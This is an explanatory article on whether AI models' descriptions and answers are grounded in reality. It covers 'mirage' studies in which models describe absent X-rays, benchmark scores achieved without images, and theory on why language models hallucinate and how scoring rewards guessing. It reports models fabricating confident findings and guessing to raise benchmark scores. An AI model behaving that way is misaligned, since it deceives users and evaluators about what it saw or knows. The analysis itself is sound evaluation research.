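# Whether AI systems' perceptions and accounts are a reliable guide to reality, and how to check them

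## What makes an account a guide to reality

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems describe images, answer factual questions, report on work they have done and generate video of places that may not exist. These outputs are all accounts, because they appear to say or show how things are. Whether an account is a reliable guide to reality depends on how the system produced it, but a reader usually sees only the result. The problem involves both computer science and epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief.

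In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray and point out anything abnormal, but they attached no X-ray. The model returned a report in the format radiologists use, listing findings (heart of normal size, lungs clear, no fluid around them) and concluding that there was no acute abnormality. Nothing in the report shows that the image was missing, since a model given a healthy patient's X-ray could have written the same words. The report might even be true of a given patient, because many people who have a chest X-ray turn out to have clear lungs. What would make such a report evidence about anyone's chest?

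### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token is for any stretch of text. A token is a word or part of a word. The program picks one token, usually with some randomness that favours the probable ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Writing a two-hundred-word report takes a few hundred repetitions.

The probabilities come from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when the model makes mistakes. They then refine the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that pass an automatic check. Training therefore favours true answers only so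 far as the examples and rewards do.

Images, search results and the results of other tools reach the model as further input. An image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, which the model processes alongside the text, while search results are added as more text. To use a tool, the model writes a request, such as one for a calculation, then other software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. A product such as ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Each addition gives the model more information for calculating the next token, but does not guarantee that the model will use it. If the picture is missing or the search fails, the model can still generate text, because some next token is still the most probable.

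Even when a model is given an image, the image can influence its account less as the account gets longer. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which models continued a partly written X-ray report. The more of the preceding report the models were given, the smaller the gap between their performance with the real image and with a blank one. Later sentences seem to rely increasingly on earlier sentences and less on the X-ray.

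Researchers disagree about how much follows from this mechanism. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that a language model tracks which words tend to follow which, and that nothing inside it separates a true continuation from a false one. On this view, its statements match the facts only when the probabilities happen to coincide with them or when an outside source constrains the text.

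Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives evidence against the claim that a language model merely moves from word to likely word. Researchers at the company, which develops the Claude models, examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They also found a pathway that makes the model decline questions by default and is switched off when the model recognizes a familiar name. Telling familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones is a more limited ability than telling truth from falsehood. Anthropic was also studying its own model, and it estimates that its method captures only a fraction of the computation.

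Another reason to doubt the strongest sceptical claim is that people in contact with the world wrote much of the text used to train these models. If Texas had a different capital, that text would be different, and a model asked to name the capital would very probably give a different answer. The model's answers depend on the world indirectly, as those of an encyclopedia reader do. The strength of this dependence will vary by subject and can be determined only by measurement.

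### Reliability, grounding and calibration

Calling a source trustworthy can mean several things, and a source can be trustworthy in one sense but not another. Reliability is the share of a source's accounts, of a stated kind and in stated conditions, that are true. The kind and conditions need stating because reliability can vary greatly with them. Suppose that 95 of every 100 scans at a clinic are normal, and that a program labels every scan "normal". The program is 95% reliable over all scans but 0% reliable over the abnormal ones, which are the reason for having it.

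An output is grounded when it depends on the thing it describes, so if the thing had been different, the output would have been different too. A stopped clock's reading is not grounded. Someone who looks at a clock stopped at three when it happens to be three forms a true belief, but the clock would have shown three at any other hour. The program that always writes "normal" also lacks grounding, even though it is usually right.

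*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula for models that answer questions about images. The formula compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers when the same question is paired with each of two plausible images. Grounding is the average difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if and only if these probabilities do not change with the image.

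The same researchers show why ordinary training does little to enforce grounding. Training penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. Write A for the answer, Q for the question, V for the image and H for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The best model that ignores images then falls short of the best model that uses them by

H(A given Q) − H(A given Q and V),

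which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. At the clinic above, the question "Is this scan normal?" leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty, against 1 bit if normal and abnormal scans were equally common. A perfect reader of scans would therefore beat a program that ignores them, and simply gives "normal" a probability of 95%, by only 0.29 bits per question. Training applies weak pressure to look at the scan when the answer is so easy to guess.

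*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four programs that write reports on three-dimensional chest CT scans. Their wording closely resembled radiologists', but many different patients received nearly the same text. All four scored below 0.20 for detecting findings on macro-F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that balances missed findings against false alarms, and one of them, CT-CHAT, caught only 3.5% of the rarest findings. A system that the researchers built to detect findings before writing scored 0.49 and caught 63% of the rarest ones, although its wording matched the reference reports less closely than CT-CHAT's did. This comparison comes from the designers of the better-scoring system, but it still shows that a report can read more like a radiologist's while depending less on the scan.

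Models often use the input they receive. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) reports that, across ten models, restoring a missing input changed the answer in a median of up to 70.1% of cases per task. The simplest test of grounding is to compare a model's responses with and without the image, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) does. A changed answer shows that the model's response depends on the image, but not necessarily on what is true of the patient. A model reading chest X-rays could respond to the hospital's label in the corner of the film, and its answers would then vary from image to image without tracking the condition of the patients' lungs.

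A source is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the statements it makes with 70% confidence are true. Calibration, too, can exist without grounding. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated without looking at the sky, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

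An inaccurate instrument can still be useful if its readings track what it measures. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high never gives a true reading, so by a strict standard it is completely unreliable. But its readings still rise and fall with the temperature, and a user who knows about the error can subtract it. A stopped clock cannot be corrected this way because its reading does not change with the time.

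### Illusion, hallucination and false frame

Accounts also go wrong in different ways, and the right check depends on the kind of error. In an illusion, the observer misperceives something that is present, as when a model given a chest X-ray mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung. People who study perception use "hallucination" for cases where the observer reports something absent, such as a pacemaker in a chest that has none. Writers on language models use the word more broadly, for any plausible but false or unsupported statement a model produces. An invented court case counts, even though the model was not perceiving anything.

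An observer in a false frame misjudges the whole situation. Asadi and colleagues introduce the idea to distinguish their X-ray case from ordinary hallucination. A model that makes up a citation for an essay invents a detail, but the rest of the situation is what its text implies, since somebody did ask for an essay. In the X-ray case, GPT-5 described an image that nobody had supplied and based its conclusion on it, which the researchers call the mirage effect. Every detail given within a false frame can still be correct. Each sentence about the heart and lungs might fit the patient, and the error would be the implied claim to have looked at an X-ray. Similarly, a system that mistakes a simulated office for a real one could describe each desk in it correctly.

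Comparing the report with the film will expose a misread skin fold or an invented pacemaker. If there is no film, the comparison can't be made, and exposing the false frame depends on someone thinking to ask whether the film arrived. Some cases mix the two kinds of error. Yang and colleagues gave several report generators an all-black image, and one of them, CURE, generated a report of a "new left lower lobe opacity" that might be pneumonia. The opacity is an invented detail, and the word "new" implies an earlier film for comparison, which the researchers had not supplied either. They used one black image, as an illustration, so the case doesn't show how often this happens with other faulty inputs.

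### How much a convincing account proves

Readers rarely have the film to hand. They have the account, and they notice whether it is convincing: fluent, specific, sure of itself, in the right professional form. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the weight that this deserves. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

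odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. When the evidence is that an account is convincing, the ratio is the share of true accounts that are convincing divided by the share of false accounts that are convincing.

Suppose that an account is as likely to be true as false before anyone reads it, and that 90% of true accounts are convincing, but so are 80% of false ones. The ratio of these two rates, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.125. Out of 100 true and 100 false accounts, 90 true and 80 false ones will be convincing, so a convincing account has a 90 in 170 chance of being true, or about 53%. If only 10% of false accounts were convincing, the likelihood ratio would be 9 and the chance would rise to 90%, even though true accounts would be no more convincing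 than before.

| True accounts that convince | False accounts that convince | Likelihood ratio | Probability of truth if the account convinces | Probability of truth if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |

A convincing account is evidence of truth only to the extent that false accounts are convincing less often. In the second row, where nearly every account reads well, a clumsy account is a stronger sign of falsehood than a polished one is of truth. If a developer improves a model's prose without improving its accuracy, the ratio moves towards 1, and readers who still treat polish as a sign of truth will be wrong more often than before.

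In the formula, a source's reliability determines the odds before the evidence. If a source has been right 95% of the time on questions of the same kind, the starting odds are 19 to 1, and a convincing presentation with a ratio of 1.125 raises the probability from 95% to about 95.5%. Nearly all of the reader's confidence should therefore come from the track record. That confidence should fall if the question differs from those in the record, as an abnormal scan does at a clinic where most scans are normal.

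Grounding affects the likelihood ratio of what an account asserts, which is separate from how well the account reads. For a report of fluid around the lungs, the ratio compares how often the source reports fluid when there is some with how often it does so when there is none. If the source's output does not vary with the patient, the ratio is 1 and the report doesn't change the odds that the patient has fluid. Similarly, a clock that stopped at three shows three whether it is three o'clock or nine, so its reading doesn't help distinguish between those times.

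A clinician reading GPT-5's report on the missing X-ray cannot tell from the wording whether the model had a scan, because the model is about as likely to write those words without a scan as with one. A log entry that the model received the image file would be much better evidence that it had one, provided such entries seldom appear when the file is missing. But the entry would not show whether the model read the scan correctly.

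## Whether a model that describes an image has seen it

Multimodal models, which accept both text and images, usually have a projector between the image encoder and the language model. The projector converts the encoder's numbers into the form the language model uses for tokens, so that the model can compute the next token from the picture and the question together. Developers commonly add images after training the language model on a huge amount of text, when it is already good at predicting answers from questions.

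The wording of a question about an image often contains clues to the answer. "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies a fracture in the chest, so someone who has never seen the X-ray could sensibly answer "a rib fracture". Multiple-choice options narrow the possible answers further. Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, once with the images and once without. On questions about documents, average accuracy was 12% without the image and 89% with it. On questions about microscope images, it was 57% without the image and 60% with it, so a good score on those questions is weak evidence that a model can read a microscope image.

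Ordinary training also gives a model no practice with missing pictures. Every question comes with the right image, so nothing penalises what the model writes when the image is absent. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had averaged over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(A given Q and no image) = sum over images V of p(A given Q and V) × p(V given Q)

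If most skin photographs in the training material show something worrying, a model asked about a missing photograph will tend to give a worrying answer too. This prediction rests on an assumption about how models behave, but one experiment fits it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, treated blank or wrong images as the right ones in 45% of cases. After further training on questions with correct images only, it did so in 96%. Part of this rise may come from the short answers in the training set, since telling the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 90%. When the researchers added blank and wrong images to the training set, with declining as the correct response, the rate fell to 6%, but the model also declined 22% of questions with correct images.

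### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues assembled Phantom-0 to measure how often models describe missing images. It has 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. They sent models the questions without any pictures, then used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

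Every model in the test, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average rate above 60%. The researchers then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a kind of instruction common in evaluations, and most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro counted ninety-eight people in a crowd photograph that did not exist. When the researchers asked what tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each described microscopic details that fit its answer.

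These rates may be somewhat too high, because a response counted as a mirage unless it mentioned that something was missing, even if it described nothing. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model and compared its verdicts with people's. It caught 96% of the mirages, but only 48% of the responses it flagged were mirages. Their test included wrong images, though, and a judge that reads only the response cannot tell when a model has correctly described the wrong picture. Phantom-0 has no images, so the error there was probably smaller.

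Asadi and colleagues got their main figures through the interfaces that other software uses to access the models. The models pointed out a missing image more often in the companies' own chat products, but that advantage largely disappeared when the researchers added a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" to the question.

They also tested what models invent by asking Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing skin photograph, heart tracing, brain scan, chest X-ray and pathology slide, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, as were melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Diseases together were considerably more frequent than "normal". The prompt stated that it came with one image, so the test shows what the model invents when it assumes it has an image, but not how often it makes that assumption. The averaging formula would predict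 this bias towards disease if medical images enter the training material mainly because they show something noteworthy. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could be told they have melanoma.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar test by a developer. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and recorded whether GPT-5.2 Thinking still tried to answer. The model invented answers more often than its predecessors. OpenAI traced part of the difference to prompts with strict output requirements, such as giving only an integer, which left no permitted way to say that the chart was missing.

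The form of the question also mattered in the test by Ahmed and colleagues. On average, the five models acknowledged the missing image in 43% of cases for documents and 49% for text in photographs, but almost never for multiple-choice questions about microscope images. They asked for the picture mostly when the answer could hardly come from anywhere else. These results are weak evidence about GPT-5.5 in particular, because it returned nothing in 79% of the cases without an image and 38% of those with one.

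### Benchmark scores without images

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and developers use benchmark scores to show how well their models understand images. Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

Across six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological, four models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of questions correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score, the share of accuracy it kept, was 71%.

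This score is above zero even for a model that learns nothing from the text, because some guesses are correct. MicroVQA offers up to five options, so random answers would be right about 20% of the time. If we subtract 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's results, it still kept about 57% of its accuracy above chance, which is a lot. The correction would be much larger on yes/no questions, where random answers are right 50% of the time.

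Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding images. Their counts from another part of the study are inconsistent with this for Gemini 3 Pro. It answered 32% of MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 percentage points. The gain was also slightly larger than the accuracy without images on MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge.

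Their most striking result concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. The researchers took a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. They trained it further on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers, without the images. On questions kept out of its training, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled those of someone who had seen the X-ray.

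The small model had learned patterns in the test, such as which answers tend to go with which wordings. Its developers had released it about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so it is unlikely to have encountered the questions earlier. The comparison with radiologists is uneven because they had not studied 100,000 similar questions. The result shows that a model can top this benchmark without being able to read an X-ray, so a top score does not establish that ability. It does not show that the multimodal models used the same shortcuts.

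Benchmark designers often look for questions that a model can answer from the text alone by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, its accuracy was lower on all three than when they left out the image without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, it did better without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. The researchers infer that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if it had an image, and reasons more cautiously when it is told that it has none. They did not examine the model's internal computation, and the instruction to guess and give a reason may have changed its answers in other ways. Whatever the cause, designers who rely on this method will miss some of these questions.

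### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Every model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then delete every question that any model got right and test the models with images on the rest. On MicroVQA, this left 240 of 1,042 questions.

| Model | Correct without images, all questions | Correct with images, all questions | Correct with images, remaining 240 |
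|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

The last column doesn't measure the models' true ability to see, because the procedure itself lowers the scores. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the 20% or so expected from random answers, and poor vision alone would not put a model below chance. The procedure deletes the questions that a model guessed correctly from the text and keeps those it guessed wrong. A model that ignored the images and always gave the same answer to the same question would therefore score zero on the remaining questions, however well it had guessed on the full test.

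B-Clean also deletes questions that nobody could answer from the text, if a model happens to guess the right answer. If three models each chose at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and that share rises with more models. Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to their five models and 500 MicroVQA questions, and it flagged 74% of the questions. Pure guessing would have flagged 71%. On open-ended questions, which have no options to guess from, the rule flagged 17.5%.

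Some of the deleted questions were probably good tests of vision. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 questions correctly with images and 456 without, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. Only 37 of its correct answers are to the 240 questions that remain. B-Clean therefore deleted at least 148 questions that GPT-5.1 got right with the image and wrong without it, because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without it. Luck will account for some of these, but hardly all. B-Clean would lose fewer of them if it asked each question several times without the image and deleted only those that models get right more often than chance.

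The researchers warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute, and offer them only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. Those comparisons also need care, because some of the gaps are small. The researchers report that the ranking changed on two of three benchmarks, but the models that swapped places were only about five questions apart on one cleaned test and ten on the other.

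The cleaned MMMU-Pro results are good evidence that models do use images. The three models scored between 67% and 73% on the 428 remaining questions, which none of them had answered correctly without the picture. A model that ignored the pictures would be very unlikely to score that high on questions with four options.

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws a broader conclusion from the study. He argues that many jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive, and that nobody should trust a household robot built on such models. Asadi and colleagues claim only that current tests often cannot distinguish high scores that depend on the images from those that don't. They write that they are not claiming that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid. The rise from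 12% to 89% on document questions also counts against any general claim that these models are blind.

### Mistakes about images that are present

A model that receives and uses an image can still misread it. In *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) collected 904 photographs of everyday scenes that are easy to misread, such as a mug of milk that appears to be upside down. On true-or-false questions about the photographs, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 81% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 67% and GPT-5.5 51%, about the same as guessing. Longer reasoning improved GPT-5.5's score only slightly, to 58% at medium reasoning effort and 56% at the highest setting.

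Planning an action was harder for most models. When the task was to put a straw in the mug, a model that misread the scene would start by turning the mug over, spilling the milk. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced a workable plan in 64% of the planning tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 39%. Another Gemini model drafted the questions and graded the plans, which may have favoured Gemini, although people checked the questions.

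Visual illusions can be used to test whether a model's answer comes from the picture it is given or from what it knows about famous pictures. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A model that calls one line longer may be responding to the arrowheads, or recognising the figure and repeating what people usually say about it. To distinguish these explanations, Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new images of 25 illusions. Some reversed the misleading elements, so that the other line should look longer, and others left them out.

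Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 answered questions about these images. When asked what was physically true, Sonnet gave the illusory answer in less than 1% of cases. When the question was how the picture looked, the illusory answers returned, and with extended reasoning Sonnet gave them in 87% of cases even after the prompt had stated the truth. For the Müller-Lyer figure, whenever Sonnet named one line as longer, it chose the one that the arrowheads make look longer. Its choice switched when the arrowheads were reversed, which shows that its answer depended on the picture.

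Other answers did not follow the picture. The Ouchi pattern is a still image that seems to move because its centre and surround have stripes in different directions. When Watanabe made all the stripes run in the same direction, which removes the illusion for people, both models still reported movement in at least 94% of cases. They seem to have recognised the figure and given the answer that usually goes with it. Watanabe cautions that even where the answers did follow the picture, the models may have learned how people describe such figures rather than anything like human perception. The experiment covered two models from one developer and allowed only one-word answers.

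### Removing or altering the input

The same test works on any model that accepts images, even without access to the model's internal workings. The tester removes or alters the image, asks the same question again and checks whether the description changes. The tester needs to repeat this several times, because a model's answers vary by chance even when the image and question stay the same.

Wrong images of the right kind are harder for a model to reject than blank or unrelated ones. After Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline unsuitable images, it treated only 0.4% of blank images and 3.5% of unrelated ones as valid, but 24% of wrong images from the same field. A model can learn to notice that an X-ray is missing without learning to check whether the X-ray it has shows what the question asks about. A hospital checking whether a system would notice a mix-up between patients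 should therefore test it with other patients' X-rays as well as blank images.

Developers can build the comparison into a product. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study in which a controlling program compared each heart-imaging model's answer with its answers when the image was removed and when the question was reworded. They report that the combined system's mirage rate fell to zero with no loss of diagnostic accuracy, but the group was testing its own system.

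An unchanged answer does not always mean that the model ignored the image. If a patient's lungs are clear, a model that reads the film and one that just expects clear lungs will give the same report. The test is most informative when the image contradicts what the question would lead anyone to expect, and editing an image can create such a case. For example, a tester could make the tallest bar in a sales chart the shortest and change nothing else. If the model still names that bar's product as the best seller, it is not getting the answer from the bars.

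## Why language models state falsehoods, and how often

Language models also make things up when no image is involved. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

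The researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain such answers in two stages. A model that learns from text tends to produce plausible falsehoods, even if the text contains none. Later training could correct this, but developers mostly judge models by tests on which guessing raises the score. The first paper was theoretical. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April and added tests of commercial models.

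### Generating statements and judging them

The theoretical argument is that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid. True statements and "I don't know" both count as valid. A system that generates only valid statements has, in effect, told them apart from false ones. If a model can't tell them apart, we should expect it to generate some falsehoods.

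To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues use the language model itself as the judge. Let V be the set of valid statements that the model might plausibly produce and E the set of false ones, and write |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. The judge takes a test in which half the items come from the same kind of text as the training data, which the argument assumes to be free of errors. The other half are random picks from E. The judge accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. For any language model,

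error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, and the misjudgement rate is the share of test items that it judges wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ (delta), is the difference between how often the model generates statements that it would accept and how often those statements occur in the kind of text it learned from. A small δ is a weak form of calibration that concerns how often the model produces those statements, not how confident it claims to be.

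The factor of 2 arises because each kind of item makes up only half the test. A falsehood that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. True statements that the model rejects lead to errors less directly. They account for some share of ordinary text, and if δ is small, statements that the model would reject make up about the same share of its output. At most |V| of those statements are valid, each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so valid statements account for only a little of that share and the rest must be false.

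Training on text tends to keep δ, the gap between how often a model generates the statements it accepts and how often they occur in text, small. If the model generated them too often, lowering all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements.

Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its answers evenly over 365 dates. If we leave out "I don't know", there is one valid answer and 364 false ones. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them. It is right about every false date but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so it misjudges half the test. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

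### Facts that appear once in the training text

A model can memorise the birthdays it has seen, so its errors depend on how often birthdays it hasn't seen come up. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only sighting of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is about 20%.

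In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of further birthday facts will concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. A model that states dates as often as the text does will state dates for these people too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. The birthdays that appear once indicate how many others are missing, but they are not necessarily ones the model gets wrong.

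With s for the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N for the number of examples and |E| for the number of wrong answers to each question, the full result is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. The third term allows for chance in which facts the training text happens to include, and it can be large. For birthdays with s at 20%, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8% before subtracting δ, while a billion guarantee about 19%. The researchers also show that a well-calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to s, so the minimum is not far below what is possible. For the capitals of countries, which appear many times, s is zero and the theorem guarantees no errors. Models rarely get capitals wrong.

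In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) report that the hallucination rate in controlled simulations rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. When they gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, the model became less well calibrated and in some cases hallucinated half as often. This fits the theorem, in which greater miscalibration (δ) lowers the minimum error rate. However, the simulations were far simpler than the training of a commercial chatbot.

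Models also state falsehoods about facts that are not rare. They are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles are usually mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store such facts less well than databases do. They make a similar point about spelling. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives tokens such as "EEP" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its working, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer.

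### What the theorem does not show

The theorem allows for AI systems that never hallucinate. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. Abstentions are far more common in its output than in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the theorem's minimum error rate falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system, which answers from a database or a calculator and abstains when neither can help. They write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", which have learned from text but have had no further training.

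In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, Vempala argues that later training could in principle eliminate hallucination. He cites OpenAI's figures showing that GPT-4 hallucinated less after this training but was also less well calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are avoidable, because models can abstain.

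A model that can search may find the birthday that its training text lacked. When the search finds nothing useful, the model again has to choose between guessing and abstaining. Some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so even a model with perfect search would sometimes need to abstain.

The theorem also does not cover falsehoods that a model learns, such as popular misconceptions, because it assumes training text without errors. Kalai and Vempala's earlier work from 2024 defines a fact as any statement that belongs to the kind of documents the model learns from, according to *Innovation* (2026). Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The later theorem avoids this by defining errors as falsehoods.

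### How scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by answering, however unsure it is. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other widely used benchmarks also give no credit for abstaining, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

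Penalties for wrong answers change the calculation. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and stating it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model gains by answering only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. (The 2025 version prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) The average points for answering are as follows, against 0 for abstaining:

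| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Examiners have long used such penalties, as in earlier versions of the American SAT. The less familiar part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty, as examiners tell candidates, and to do so in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests that few developers advertise.

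A model with higher accuracy can also state far more falsehoods. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini to only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower accuracy had come from abstaining.

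This shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it is weaker evidence that models guess because of those scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, so any difference in its behaviour would need an explanation other than missing knowledge. The link to incentives is most direct when developers use a benchmark's questions for training as well as testing, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes for GSM8K. On that benchmark, any response without the right number scores zero, including an honest refusal. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it was less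 accurate than o4-mini.

Better scoring might not be enough to stop models from guessing. In an essay republished by ScienceAlert, Wei Xing discusses the OpenAI paper and argues that companies have commercial reasons to let models guess, because users want confident answers and measuring uncertainty takes more computation. Kalai and colleagues themselves concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions penalties but keep guessing otherwise.

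### Error rates when abstentions count separately

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models with default settings and no instruction about guessing. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The researchers published each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1, and the other figures here follow from those two:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
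|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
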